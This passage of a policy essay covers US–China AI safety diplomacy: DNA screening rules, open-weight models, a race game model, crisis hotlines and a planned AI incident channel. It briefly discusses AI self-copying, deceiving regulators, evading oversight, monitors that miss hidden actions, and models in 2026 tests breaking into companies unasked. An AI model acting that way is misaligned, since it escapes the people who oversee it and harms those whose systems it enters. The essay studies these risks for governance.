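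China has no national rule that requires screening, though according to ChinaTalk, one article of its Biosecurity Law could support such a rule. ChinaTalk recommends screening as a subject for the AI talks because neither government would weaken itself by acting alone. Each could require its own suppliers to screen, then tell the other how many orders the suppliers checked and how many they sent to a person for review, without naming suspicious customers. These would be parallel measures of the kind Sheehan recommends, with some figures to show that each country had acted.

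#### American rules in 2026

American companies have asked for a legal requirement to screen DNA orders, because those that screen must compete with others that avoid the expense. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The requirement would place little burden on the AI companies, because DNA suppliers would do the screening. By mid-November Congress had not passed a bill.

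| Measure | Who would have to comply | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 federal framework | Researchers with federal money, buying from suppliers that said they screened | Replaced |
| National policy of 5 November 2026 | Researchers with federal life-science money, buying from suppliers that meet federal standards | Issued, with full force due in October 2027 |
| Senate bill S. 3741 | DNA suppliers generally | Not passed |
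| House bill H.R. 10197 | DNA suppliers generally | Not passed |

The November policy goes well beyond the framework it replaced. Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through screening that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

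The new US policy on synthetic DNA doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in the journal *Science*, includes other objections from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that an attacker could order many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy doesn't cover DNA printers already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST has the money for the work.

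The government also plans to publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers need the list to know where they can buy. But the Institute for Progress essay warns that a public list lets attackers see which companies to avoid, and the essay's case for partial coverage depends on attackers not knowing this.

American rules can still change behaviour abroad. A German supplier interviewed for the essay had bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) expects access to the American market to spread screening without multilateral diplomacy. Chinese suppliers that sell to American universities would have the same reason to improve their screening.

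### Models that nobody can recall

The leading American AI companies keep their best models on their own computers and sell access, while most leading Chinese developers publish the parameters of their best models. Two cases from 2026 show how much this difference affects what a government can do.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. On 12 June the US government used export controls to forbid foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

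The order worked because users could reach the models only through computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published Fable's parameters on 9 June, people abroad could have copied them in the three days before the order, which would not have affected those copies. But the order also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that Washington can't switch off, so it may have strengthened the case for Chinese open-weight models.

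Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

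Removing hacking material from a model's training data should protect against misuse for longer than teaching the model to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals can't recover knowledge the model never had. But a user can still retrain a published model on hacking material from elsewhere. Moonshot accepted a lower score without any agreement between Washington and Beijing, so this was a parallel measure by a company. It may have done so because it worried about criminals, or about giving Washington another reason to punish Chinese developers.

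An agreement on open-weight models could only affect models whose parameters developers haven't yet published. Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November, 12 days after releasing the model to users. Such a gap gives outsiders a last chance to find a serious problem while the developer can still withhold the parameters. The two governments could more easily agree to encourage this gap than to ban open weights, because Beijing would resist a ban and Washington's 2025 AI plan praises open models for their "geostrategic value".

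### Who should be in the room

MacCarthy and Schonander blame the disappointing Geneva meeting of 2024 partly on who attended. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while foreign-policy officials led the Chinese team, and the talks drifted into politics and trade. The US government then made this mismatch between the delegations harder to fix. A few months later, it hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China, according to Geopolitechs.

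Before the 2026 talks, there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. Someone that senior can make commitments but probably can't judge whether a test of an AI model is any good. MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to pair senior officials with technical experts.

That would improve on Geneva but leave out the people who know most about the models. When an AI agent breaks into a company, for example, its developer holds the most useful logs. Companies also have their own interests. An American developer might use safety talks to slow a Chinese competitor, and a Chinese developer might attend to learn American methods. It would make sense to keep company engineers out of decisions but include them in unofficial working groups, and officials should be able to reach them quickly after an incident. The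 unofficial US–China biosecurity talks of April 2024 already included people from industry, according to NTI.

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) gives practical advice for such meetings. The report, from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends inviting mostly technical people, forbidding them to share technical specifics, and keeping who said what confidential. Including experts from other countries could make the meeting feel less like a contest. The report also advises against dwelling on military uses, because they encourage people to think about winning. The two presidents have talked about military AI more than once, so that subject probably needs separate meetings with different people.

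#### What experts can safely discuss

IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that participants in such talks might spread knowledge of how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use abilities, or reveal how capable their country's or company's systems are. The middle column of the table lists some topics that IAPS considers valuable and unlikely to lead to either. The last column lists information that participants should probably keep to themselves, judging by these two risks.

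| Subject | What experts can discuss | What they should probably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | How developers assess risks and use outside auditors before release | Results for unreleased models |
| Tests of models | How to govern testing, and how to test whether a model could evade human oversight | Detailed methods for testing weapons skills |
| Safety techniques | Ways to spot unusual behaviour, or to keep several AI systems safe when they interact | Techniques that also make models much more capable |
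| Spread of dangerous knowledge | When researchers should hold back a publication | The research they held back |

Moonshot's engineers could tell their American counterparts how they decided what to remove from Kimi's training data and whether removing it made the model worse at ordinary programming. They shouldn't say which documents contributed most to its hacking ability, because other developers could then add those documents to their own training data.

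IAPS also lists possible routes to catastrophic misuse as a safe topic. In biology, the topic is safe only when discussed in general terms, because a description detailed enough to block a route may also help someone follow it.

Chinese experts worry instead that joint testing could be used to collect intelligence on their companies. Geopolitechs reports that they would probably refuse deep inspection of a model's parameters, code and training data. Anyone can already examine the parameters of a Chinese open-weight model, so this objection matters most for training data and unpublished models. Americans can study many of China's best models without permission, but Chinese researchers can't do the same with closed American ones, so Beijing could fairly ask for something in return.

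### Could AI testing standards spread the same way?

DNA screening would be a good subject for the AI talks, but it is only a partial model for testing AI. A DNA supplier compares each order with a list of sequences known to be dangerous. Even that list has been hard to agree on. Industry had asked governments for nearly two decades to specify which sequences to regulate, and by June 2026 no government had done so in enough detail, according to IFP. AI testers have a harder task because they must look for abilities that perhaps nobody has anticipated.

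Mistakes are also harder to correct with open-weight AI models. A DNA company that approves a bad order can improve its software before the next one arrives, but the developer of an open-weight model can't take back an unsafe version, even after publishing a safer one. Screening also costs DNA companies little. One study put the cost of checking a customer at $1.18 with AI assistance and $14.04 with a human reviewer, and a gene typically costs $70 to $210. A failed safety test could delay an AI model worth far more, so the developer would have a stronger reason to choose an easy test.

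The DNA companies' experience is most useful as a lesson about enforcement. Fake orders exposed weaknesses that the companies' own assurances had hidden, and the US government no longer relies mainly on those assurances. Outsiders can test public AI models in a similar way, as American officials did with DeepSeek's. Washington and Beijing could agree on a few common tests, let each other run them on any public model and compare the results, without waiting for developers to certify themselves.

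Buyers could then put pressure on developers, as American grant rules did on the German DNA supplier. This would work best on companies that sell access to their models, and less well on open-weight models, because someone who wants an unsafe one can download it for free. Chinese companies might also distrust an American examiner. The group behind a widely used free DNA screening tool chose to host it in Switzerland so that no single country would appear to control it, and an AI testing body might need to do the same.

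Any common test would need to be replaced often. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, report that screening only gene-length orders is already insufficient because of new ways to join short DNA fragments. They work for Sentinel Bio, one of the strongest supporters of screening, and say they would give screening lower priority if it stopped being effective. The US policy on DNA calls for a review at least every four years. An AI test reviewed only every four years would miss several generations of models.

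## Whether fear of losing control of AI is a shared interest

Developers and officials in China and the United States would have more reason to share testing methods if they were trying to prevent the same danger. Supporters of cooperation often say they are, because an AI system that people couldn't stop would threaten both countries. Xi Jinping has named this danger in public, and so have scientists and company heads in the United States. There is much less evidence that either government would give up an advantage to avoid it, and even if both feared losing control of AI, they could still race each other to develop it.

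### Three dangers that talks often merge

Talks about "AI risk" usually mix three dangers, and the two governments don't share them equally.

Preventing misuse by non-state actors comes closest to a common interest. Neither government wants a terrorist to make a pathogen with a chatbot's help, and Bessent gave this as the purpose of the talks in May 2026. But a government may be less strict with criminals who attack only foreigners. The remedies would also affect the two countries unequally, since limits on open-weight models would mainly hurt Chinese developers.

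Accidents are a second danger, and loss of control is the extreme case. The models that broke into real companies during tests in 2026 did things nobody had asked for, but their developers could still switch them off. An accident of that size may harm one country and only embarrass the other. An AI system that nobody could stop would threaten both countries, whoever built it. But each country may also expect to gain from the risky research that could lead to such a system, if nothing goes wrong.

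The third danger, deliberate use of AI by the other state, isn't shared at all. Each government wants to limit what its rival can do without limiting itself, so any restraint would have to come from a bargain.

The phrase "human control" makes these differences easy to miss. A commander who keeps a person in charge of AI weapons is less likely to start a war by accident, but can still start one on purpose. The 2024 nuclear statement therefore reduces the danger of accidental war but does little to prevent deliberate war.

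### What Chinese leaders have said

Xi gave the clearest Chinese statement on losing control of AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", and said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

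The second phrase is more informative. Chinese officials have called for "controllable" AI for years, but that can also mean political control or cybersecurity. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, says the July speech contains Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. Xi had raised the idea at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. Arcesati also notes that Xi separated "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which might show concern about flaws in the models themselves as well as about the people who use them. Her comments appear in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

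In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, points out that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing. Lu thinks they saw the danger as distant while Chinese models lagged, and began to address it as those models approached the frontier.

Chinese diplomats may put less weight on the new phrase. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the words about human control but omits the sentence about forestalling its loss. The summary shortens the whole speech, so the omission is hardly a retraction.

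China's 2025 national emergency response plan lists AI security alongside more familiar hazards such as epidemics, but the category is broad enough to include fraud and ordinary system failures. A national AI safety framework deals more specifically with loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), the 2024 version called for preventing autonomous behaviour that could rival human control, and the 2025 version added principles to stop AI from escaping human control. The framework is guidance, so it doesn't show that any developer has changed its work. The government is also writing rules for AI agents that would leave decisions with the user, and these would affect products more directly.

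Some of the Chinese alarm about AI is about the United States. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese authorities regard closed American models such as Mythos as a national security risk. That is mainly a fear of what Americans might do with a model they still control, so better control would not reduce that fear.

### What American leaders have said

In the United States, the warnings come mostly from companies and scientists, while the president publicly opposes new rules. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the United Nations Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. That week Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

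Hours later, Xi stood beside Trump at the White House and repeated that AI must remain under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, suggests that Xi borrowed the wording from speakers at the Security Council the day before. But Xi had used almost the same words in July, so they look more like a settled Chinese position.

American officials have been more active than Trump's remarks suggest. Bessent proposed the incident channel during the same week. In April, the *Wall Street Journal* had described a standing effort within the administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems. That effort shows that someone in Washington considers these risks worth watching, though it doesn't commit the government to slowing down because of them.

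### What the scientists have agreed

Scientists have gone further than either government. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together prominent Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both Turing Award winners. In their first statement, from Ditchley in England, they called for coordinated global action. In their second, from Beijing, they set out "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself autonomously or deceiving regulators.

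These are much more precise than "human control", because an engineer can test whether a model copies itself to another computer. They show that leading scientists in both countries can describe the danger in the same terms. They provide little evidence of how common the worry is among Chinese scientists, since people who attend a dialogue on AI safety are probably worried already.

Three American specialists made a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control of AI, and they describe it in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026). Steven Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official now at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, presented a method for spotting early signs of loss of control, adapted from the way intelligence agencies watch for signs of a coming attack. Mark Beall, formerly of the Pentagon, drew on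 both Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Karson Elmgren explained how several layers of monitoring, some run by other AI systems, could oversee models too complex for people to supervise alone.

They spoke at Fudan University and at a forum in Beijing, met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives, and concluded that there was a basis for structured talks. Their account describes the American arguments in some detail but doesn't report what any Chinese participant said. It is good evidence that Chinese institutions will host a discussion about losing control of AI, but only weak evidence of what they believe.

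### Conviction or diplomatic language

A leader can warn about losing control of AI without giving anything up, and may benefit from doing so. Lu notes that China has more reason to show that it shares foreign concerns as its models compete for foreign customers. Lu leaves open whether the change is opportunistic and whether action will follow.

Documents written for a domestic audience are a better test than speeches to foreigners. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 such documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, including laws, official standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. The researchers read them in the original languages, marked 430 passages that mentioned a risk or a way of governing AI, and graded how closely the two countries agreed on each subject.

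They graded agreement as strong on only two risks, unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how a system works, and as moderate on dangerous capabilities. Within that last category, they found "some evidence" of Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human oversight, but far more discussion of these in the American documents. Chinese testers tended to treat weapons-related answers as forbidden content, and one Chinese safety benchmark put hazardous chemicals in the same broad class as gambling and pornography. The question in the American documents was how much a model would add to an attacker's ability.

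The study's evidence is now dated for both countries. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, more than two years before Xi's speech. Much of their American material came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later cancelled. The grades are also matters of judgement, because the researchers settled disagreements by discussion and didn't calculate how often they agreed.

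Actions that require sacrifice would be more convincing than speeches or documents as evidence that a government fears losing control of AI. A government with this fear would require developers to test whether their models can evade oversight, and would hold back a valuable model that failed. The most convincing step would be to apply the same rules to its own military and intelligence agencies, though outsiders would rarely learn of it.

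Restrictions alone could be misleading evidence that a government fears losing control of AI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects Beijing to add testing before release and to tighten the rules on what developers may publish. Arcesati warns that limits on Chinese open-weight models could reflect a wish to stop know-how from leaking abroad. If Beijing blocks advanced models that pass control tests and approves weaker ones that fail, it is probably protecting secrets. Washington's record is also ambiguous. Its June 2026 order forced Anthropic to withdraw a leading model, but the order was about foreign access.

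Companies can supply evidence too. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. If a Chinese developer made a similar claim and identified the test result that caused the delay, American experts could judge whether the explanation made technical sense. Sheehan hopes detailed talks will reveal this kind of understanding.

### Why a shared fear may not stop a race

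Suppose both governments sincerely fear losing control of AI. Each can develop AI cautiously or race to be first, and each cares only about its own result. The numbers below are illustrative.

If both countries are cautious, each gets 4. A country that races alone and wins gets 5, and the one left behind gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing also carries some chance that people lose control of AI, in which case both countries get 0. In this example, that chance is the same whether one country races or both do, and it is zero if both are cautious.

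If its rival is cautious, a country does better by racing only if the chance of losing control is below 20%. At 20%, racing gives it an 80% chance of a payoff of 5, for an average of 4, the same as caution. At 30%, the average falls to 3.5. A country that puts the risk above 20% should therefore hold back, provided its rival does too.

If a country expects its rival to race, fear of losing control of AI doesn't change its best choice. If it holds back, it gets 0 whether its rival wins or loses control. If it races, it gets 2 as long as nothing goes wrong, so racing is better unless disaster is certain. Two governments that both put the chance of disaster at 80% would still race if each expected the other to.

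The last column of the table shows how sure a government must be that its rival will be cautious before caution is the better choice.

| Chance of losing control | Caution, if the rival is cautious | Racing, if the rival is cautious | Racing, if the rival races | How sure of the rival's caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 4.5 | 1.8 | Caution never pays |
| 30% | 4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | At least 74% |
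| 50% | 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | At least 40% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | At least 12% |

At 50%, for example, a government that thinks its rival has a 40% chance of being cautious expects a payoff of 1.6 from caution (40% of 4). Racing pays 2.5 if the rival is cautious and 1 if the rival races, which also averages 1.6. Caution is better if the government thinks the chance is above 40%.

Greater fear therefore means each side needs less assurance, but still some. Both governments also have to be afraid. If Washington put the chance of losing control of AI at 50% and Beijing put it at 10%, Beijing would race whatever Washington did, and Washington, if it knew this, would race too. So it matters whether Xi means what he says. Beijing has the same problem with Trump, whose public remarks give it little reason to expect American caution.

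The result depends heavily on treating defeat as no better than disaster. Suppose instead that being left behind were worth 1, and that a second racer raised the chance of losing control from 30% to 70%. Staying out would then be worth 0.7 and joining only 0.6, so a country might sensibly let its rival go ahead. Leaders who believe the winner will dominate the loser won't accept that reasoning. Reassuring each side that it could live with second place might therefore encourage restraint as much as warning it about runaway AI.

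### The same interest in biosecurity

A shared interest should lead to action more readily in biosecurity than in AI, because the two countries have little to gain from competing. Neither wants terrorists to obtain a pathogen, and neither benefits much from letting its companies sell dangerous DNA carelessly.

The experts have made clear progress. More than 20 American and Chinese experts spent part of an online meeting in April 2024 defining key terms, according to NTI, which convened the talks jointly with CACDA, the Chinese arms control association. The two groups met again in Beijing in November 2025. That meeting led to a joint statement, which Dai Huaicheng of CACDA and Jaime Yassif of NTI signed as co-chairs.

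The statement makes seven calls to the international community. NTI and CACDA want countries to:

- make it a shared priority to prevent non-state actors from misusing biology;
- assess new biological risks together, including those from AI;
- develop technical safeguards for AI tools used in biology;
- pursue compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers;
- support experts in drafting joint standards for overseeing dual-use research;
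- write national and international rules against "mirror life";
- train the next generation of specialists through exchanges and workshops.

Mirror life would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural organisms. Nobody has made any, but scientists fear that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. NTI and CACDA say that nobody should ever create them. This is the closest biological parallel to losing control of AI, because mirror bacteria could spread unstoppably and would threaten every country. But agreement was easy because a country gains little by making them first. In the race example, the prize for going ahead would be far below 4.

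The two groups also reached agreement by leaving subjects out of the statement, which concentrates on non-state actors and doesn't mention state weapons programmes, inspections under the BWC or the dispute over the origins of COVID-19. AI negotiators could likewise start with criminals and terrorists, but an agreement on misuse would be little evidence that they could also agree on loss of control.

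There is little evidence that the statement has changed anything in practice. NTI presents it as a result of the Beijing meeting and promises more meetings, but names no law based on it and no company or laboratory that has acted on it. The American policy of November 2026 requires some of the screening proposed in the statement, but American companies had been asking for such rules, and nobody appears to have credited the talks with China. China still has no national rule requiring such screening.

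A year is a short time to change a law, and the statement asks for screening "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", which sets no deadline or common standard for either government. But so far, in an area where the two countries share an interest and are not racing each other, they have a well-chosen list of things to do and there is no sign that the list led either government to do them. In AI, a country that holds back could lose its lead, so a joint declaration about loss of control would deserve even less confidence until rules or budgets changed.

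### Safety work that rivals could share

Governments that can't agree on restraint could still cooperate on research. American and Chinese researchers already work together to some extent. China has been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint work in each of four kinds of research could make AI more capable in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm. The table lists some of the concerns the paper raises, along with work that should carry less risk.

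| Kind of research | Main concerns | Less risky work |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing a developer used | Inspectors could learn how a site protects itself, or a rival could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Developing methods in the open and paying people to find flaws |
| Protocols, such as common safety procedures | A country could shape the rules to favour its own companies | Writing down what both sides already know |
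| Infrastructure, such as shared computers | A rival could use it to build harmful systems or tamper with it | Software for running tests |
| Evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do | Methods that draw out a model's best performance could also improve it | Finding out when test results are unreliable |

They judged verification and protocols the easier places to start. Tests are more delicate because a technique for measuring what a model can do may also improve it. For example, researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks.

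This supports trial inspections of data centres and is a reason for caution about starting with comparisons of tests for weapons skills. Siddiqui and colleagues are closer to the second approach. They recommend that officials discuss which national-security capabilities to test for and what results should cause alarm. The two recommendations are compatible if officials agree on what to test for and which results are alarming without sharing their methods for eliciting the skills. Siddiqui and colleagues would leave ordinary product reliability to standards bodies and newer subjects, such as using AI to test AI, to unofficial talks.

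Neither paper shows that any topic is safe in practice. Bucknall and colleagues reasoned through the dangers and didn't study leaks from real projects. All 22 of them work at Western institutions, and Chinese experts might worry more about inspectors in their data centres, for example. The two papers also aren't independent, because Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both. He works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings. Both papers state that they didn't try to identify the most valuable topics, so a topic may look promising partly because little depends on it, which isn't true of the weapons topics that did well in Kimmel's poll.

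A few of the less risky topics do bear directly on loss of control. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in evaluating the systems that monitor and restrain AI than in testing the models themselves. American and Chinese researchers could agree on how to measure whether a monitor detects a model copying itself or hiding its actions. They should probably not exchange lists of what their own monitors miss, since an attacker could use them. The two countries could also agree on what counts as an AI incident, a definition they need for the planned channel anyway.

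A government might even give a safety technique to a rival. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. The same reasoning applies to a technique that stops an AI system from copying itself without permission.

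In the race example, however, the effect of a better safety technique depends on whether the countries are already racing. If both are, and the technique cuts the chance of losing control from 30% to 15%, each country's expected payoff rises from 1.4 to 1.7. If both are being cautious, the same improvement brings the risk below the 20% threshold, so racing becomes worthwhile again. The United States and China are already competing hard, so sharing such a technique would probably help, but it could also remove one of the few reasons either has to slow down.

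## Whether channels stay open in a crisis

If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory and began breaking into computers in the other country, both governments would probably want to stop it, and one might need to warn the other within hours. They have had a telephone line for emergencies since 1998. In most crises, China has answered late or not at all and then gone back to talking once the worst was over. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 could work better, because a warning about one's own accident doesn't need a reply. But by early December neither government appeared to have opened it.

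### The cyber working group and the cyber hotline

The official cyber working group first met in July 2013, and China suspended it ten months later. *Cyber Détente is Possible* (Austin, 2014) points out that China stayed in the talks after Snowden exposed American spying, and left only when the United States charged five serving Chinese army officers in May 2014. But Snowden's leaks embarrassed Washington and so gave China little reason to leave, which made the charges a much harder test of whether the talks would continue.

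Five weeks after the charges, American diplomats were asking China to restart the group (Pennington, 2014, *U.S. seeks resumption of cyber talks with China*). Beijing wanted Washington to withdraw the charges first, but Washington didn't, and the group never resumed. Austin blames the charges alone for the breakdown, but for the United States they may have been worth losing the group. Chinese hacking of companies began to fall within months of the charges, after ten months of talks had produced no visible change.

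In September 2015, Obama and Xi promised a cyber hotline along with their pledge on trade secrets. Officials were to use it for problems that arose when one country answered the other's requests for help with malicious hacking. *China and the U.S. are an Unlikely Duo to Combat Cybercrime* (Hackett, 2015) lists the hotline among the main results of the first ministerial meeting that December. It began operating in 2016, and in October 2017 the two governments were still promising to make full use of it.

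Nobody appears to have published a case of either government using the hotline. It may still have been used, since police discussing a fraud case have no reason to announce their calls. But the ministerial talks that supervised the hotline lapsed after 2017, and in August 2022 China suspended cooperation on criminal cases, which was the hotline's purpose. There is no sign that Washington used it to complain about Volt Typhoon, the most serious hacking dispute since then.

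### Calls between leaders and between armed forces

The United States and China have two main publicly known crisis lines. Their presidents have had a secure telephone link since 1998, and their defence officials have had the Defense Telephone Link since 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened when American officials tried to reach China through these lines or by other means.

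| Year | Event | Attempted contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to Washington | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan island | The US ambassador calls the Foreign Ministry | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
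| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | Americans radio the ship | The ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | Chinese commanders fear an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley, the top US officer, calls his counterpart | Milley gets through |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | The US defence secretary and Milley try to call | Neither reaches anyone |
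| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence secretary calls | China refuses the call |

Karson and Koh give a harsher account of the first two cases in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, writing that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered in both 1999 and 2001. In Freeman and McFarland's more detailed account, the first answer was late and the second call came from an ambassador, not a president. Twelve hours is still a long time if the problem is an AI agent, which can take thousands of actions in that time.

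The defence link would be too slow in a crisis even if China wanted to answer. Karson and Koh report that a call requires 48 hours' notice. They also say that China never formally suspended the link after Pelosi's visit. It cancelled several other military talks and left the link unused as part of the same protest.

The main success is Milley's 2020 call to his Chinese counterpart. According to Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Milley reportedly promised to call ahead of time if the United States were going to attack. Freeman and McFarland write that people in unofficial (Track II) talks had passed China's fears on to the Pentagon, so Milley knew what the Chinese needed to hear.

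The public record probably makes the lines look worse than they are. Ruhl notes that most crisis communications are classified. American officials have a motive to publicise a refused call, since it makes China look reckless, and less reason to reveal one that worked. The United States has also ignored a warning. In 1950 Beijing signalled indirectly that it would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Washington didn't ask whether to take this seriously, and China entered the war.

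#### The maritime talks

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, also signed in 1998, has lasted better. Officers from the two countries meet under it to discuss safety at sea and in the air, including dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. China cancelled the meetings after Pelosi's visit, but they resumed in Hawaii in April 2024.

These talks review incidents afterwards, so they can't replace a crisis line, and it isn't clear how much they have improved safety. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The talks were suspended for about half of those two years, so it's hard to tell whether they were failing to prevent interceptions or whether suspending them led to more.

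### Why China doesn't pick up

One explanation is a slow chain of command. Freeman and McFarland describe a Chinese system in which orders flow down more easily than information flows up. A junior official who spoke to the Americans without permission could be accused of being under foreign influence. So nobody wants to answer until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days. This explanation fits the crises of 1999 and 2001 well.

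In 2023, China's Defence Ministry publicly explained its refusal to talk by saying that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The refusal was a deliberate signal. Chinese strategists write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a leader who takes the first call gives up some of that opportunity. China can also suspend some talks while continuing others. In 2014, it suspended the cyber group but concluded two agreements with Washington on avoiding military crises.

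The third explanation is a Chinese argument that crisis lines reward risky behaviour. American ships and aircraft regularly operate near China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. A reliable hotline would make their missions safer, so China fears it would encourage more of them. Freeman and McFarland compare this to giving seatbelts to speeding drivers. The argument is coherent, but it can't be the full explanation, because China keeps negotiating new lines after each crisis. The two suggest that Beijing values the negotiations as a way to repair relations, whether or not it intends to use the lines.

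Hu Bo of Peking University says that China is the weaker military power, so it can't safely be as open as the United States. The Soviet Union was closer to the United States in military strength, which may help explain why Moscow and Washington used their hotline dozens of times. China is also behind in AI, so it could be cautious about an AI channel for the same reason.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Freeman and McFarland like Ruhl's idea for a text line on which an official could confirm receiving a message without having to answer it. That would help with a slow chain of command. The original Washington–Moscow hotline also carried text, and its operators exchanged test messages every hour. But no equipment will help if China is refusing to talk in order to make a point.

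### What the two governments had built by December

On 20 September 2026, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Beijing hadn't yet said whether it accepted. Within a week, both governments had announced a channel.

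American officials first proposed the Defense Telephone Link in the early 2000s and didn't get an agreement until 2008. The two governments agreed on the AI channel faster, partly because they left so much out, including a definition of an incident. In early October, Bessent still described a notification process as something he planned to propose, and said he thought Beijing would agree (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

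Bessent thought so because Chinese officials had been surprised by the power of their own open-weight models. He cited a case in which Kimi, Moonshot's model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is an American official's guess about Chinese thinking, but the example is a good one because an American company may be the first to notice that a Chinese system is leaking, and Beijing would want to hear about it.

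By mid-November there was still little visible progress on the channel. Bessent said it would carry prompt notices of serious incidents but gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A few days later, EconoTimes summarised Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria for giving notice or a common understanding of how to respond, either side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting then did not mention the channel.

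Washington also sets limits on dialogue. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). A channel used only for warnings should be easier to defend against that objection than talks about common rules.

### The design IAPS proposed

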